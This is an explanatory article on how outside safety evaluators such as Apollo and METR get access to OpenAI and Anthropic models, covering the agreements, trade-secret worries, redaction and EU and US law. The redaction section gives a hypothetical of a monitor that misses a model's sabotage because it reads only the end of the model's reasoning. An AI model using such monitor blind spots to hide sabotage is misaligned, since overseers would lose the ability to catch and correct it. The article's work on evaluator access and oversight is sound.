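Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the agreements. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to retract quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access while he still worked there. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. The three may have a grievance against OpenAI, but the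 published terms support their main point.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question.

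That is a reasonable way to run a narrow evaluation, but it limits what evaluators can conclude. Mowshowitz notes in thezvi that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still considers them worthwhile and hopes they lead to something broader. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December, Nightingale's researchers were warning that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

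### Trade secrets and the right to publish

The companies say they worry that evaluators will leak valuable information. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators' staff would take secrets to rivals, and the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

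Anthropic disputed part of this account. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

The worry about leaks has some basis. Logits and activations can reveal a model's dimensions and some of its weights, and an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally pass know-how between them. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

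Most of these risks have ordinary remedies. Charnock and colleagues list temporary accounts that expire, access limited to what each person needs, logs of every file opened, and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not remove them. These measures limit what information leaves the company without requiring it to control the evaluators' conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a liaison at the company, since its staff may have little time to help.

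Redaction is harder to get right, because the information a company wants to keep secret can also be the evidence for a finding. Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitor misses sabotage because it reads only the last part of a model's reasoning. The company could reasonably want to keep the monitor's design private, since an attacker could exploit it. But readers who are told only that the monitor has a weakness can't judge how serious it is.

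Apollo's agreement partly addresses this by letting Apollo disclose the limits on its assessment. OpenAI may remove confidential details, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule is stricter for information from conversations with employees, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to publish that. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the assessment.

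A company can also influence a report without using any formal power. Evaluators who depend on being invited back have a reason to be gentle, even with full editorial rights. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack over three visits to OpenAI, which took six days instead of the planned two. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also acknowledged that they had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents.

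More access can also give a small team more material than it can analyse by hand. The investigators had so many transcripts that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, quotes one investigator complaining that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Six people with access to every activation in a large training run would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

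Evaluators have responded with their own minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from September calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In October, METR proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it wants access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Apollo also asks for employee-level access, with all relevant data and logs, so that a developer can't hide unfavourable information.

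These proposals would help evaluators study activations, because with the code and the machines they could run their own interpretability experiments. The proposals are also stronger than a right to see "internals", which a company could satisfy by providing a list of features it had chosen.

### What the law requires

The companies entered these agreements voluntarily. OpenAI links its own to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026. The accord includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures, but it doesn't specify how evaluators should work, so it sets no minimum for access.

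Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when other information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through an interface or other suitable technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention activations, though its wording seems broad enough to cover them. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, but the article doesn't give METR or Apollo their own right to demand access.

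The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals with outside evaluators more directly. Companies that sign it agree to give them "appropriate" access to the model, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, and that the Code doesn't spell out what each involves. They match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. If they are right, a company could meet the "best practice" standard with black-box access, and only the other two would involve access to internals. They expect the standards to change as practice improves, so wider use of deeper access could raise what the Code requires.

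California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It doesn't give third parties a right to access a model's activations or weights. An audit law in another state could go further, but it would need to name activations, gradients or interventions. Otherwise, a developer could argue that a private chat interface was sufficient access.
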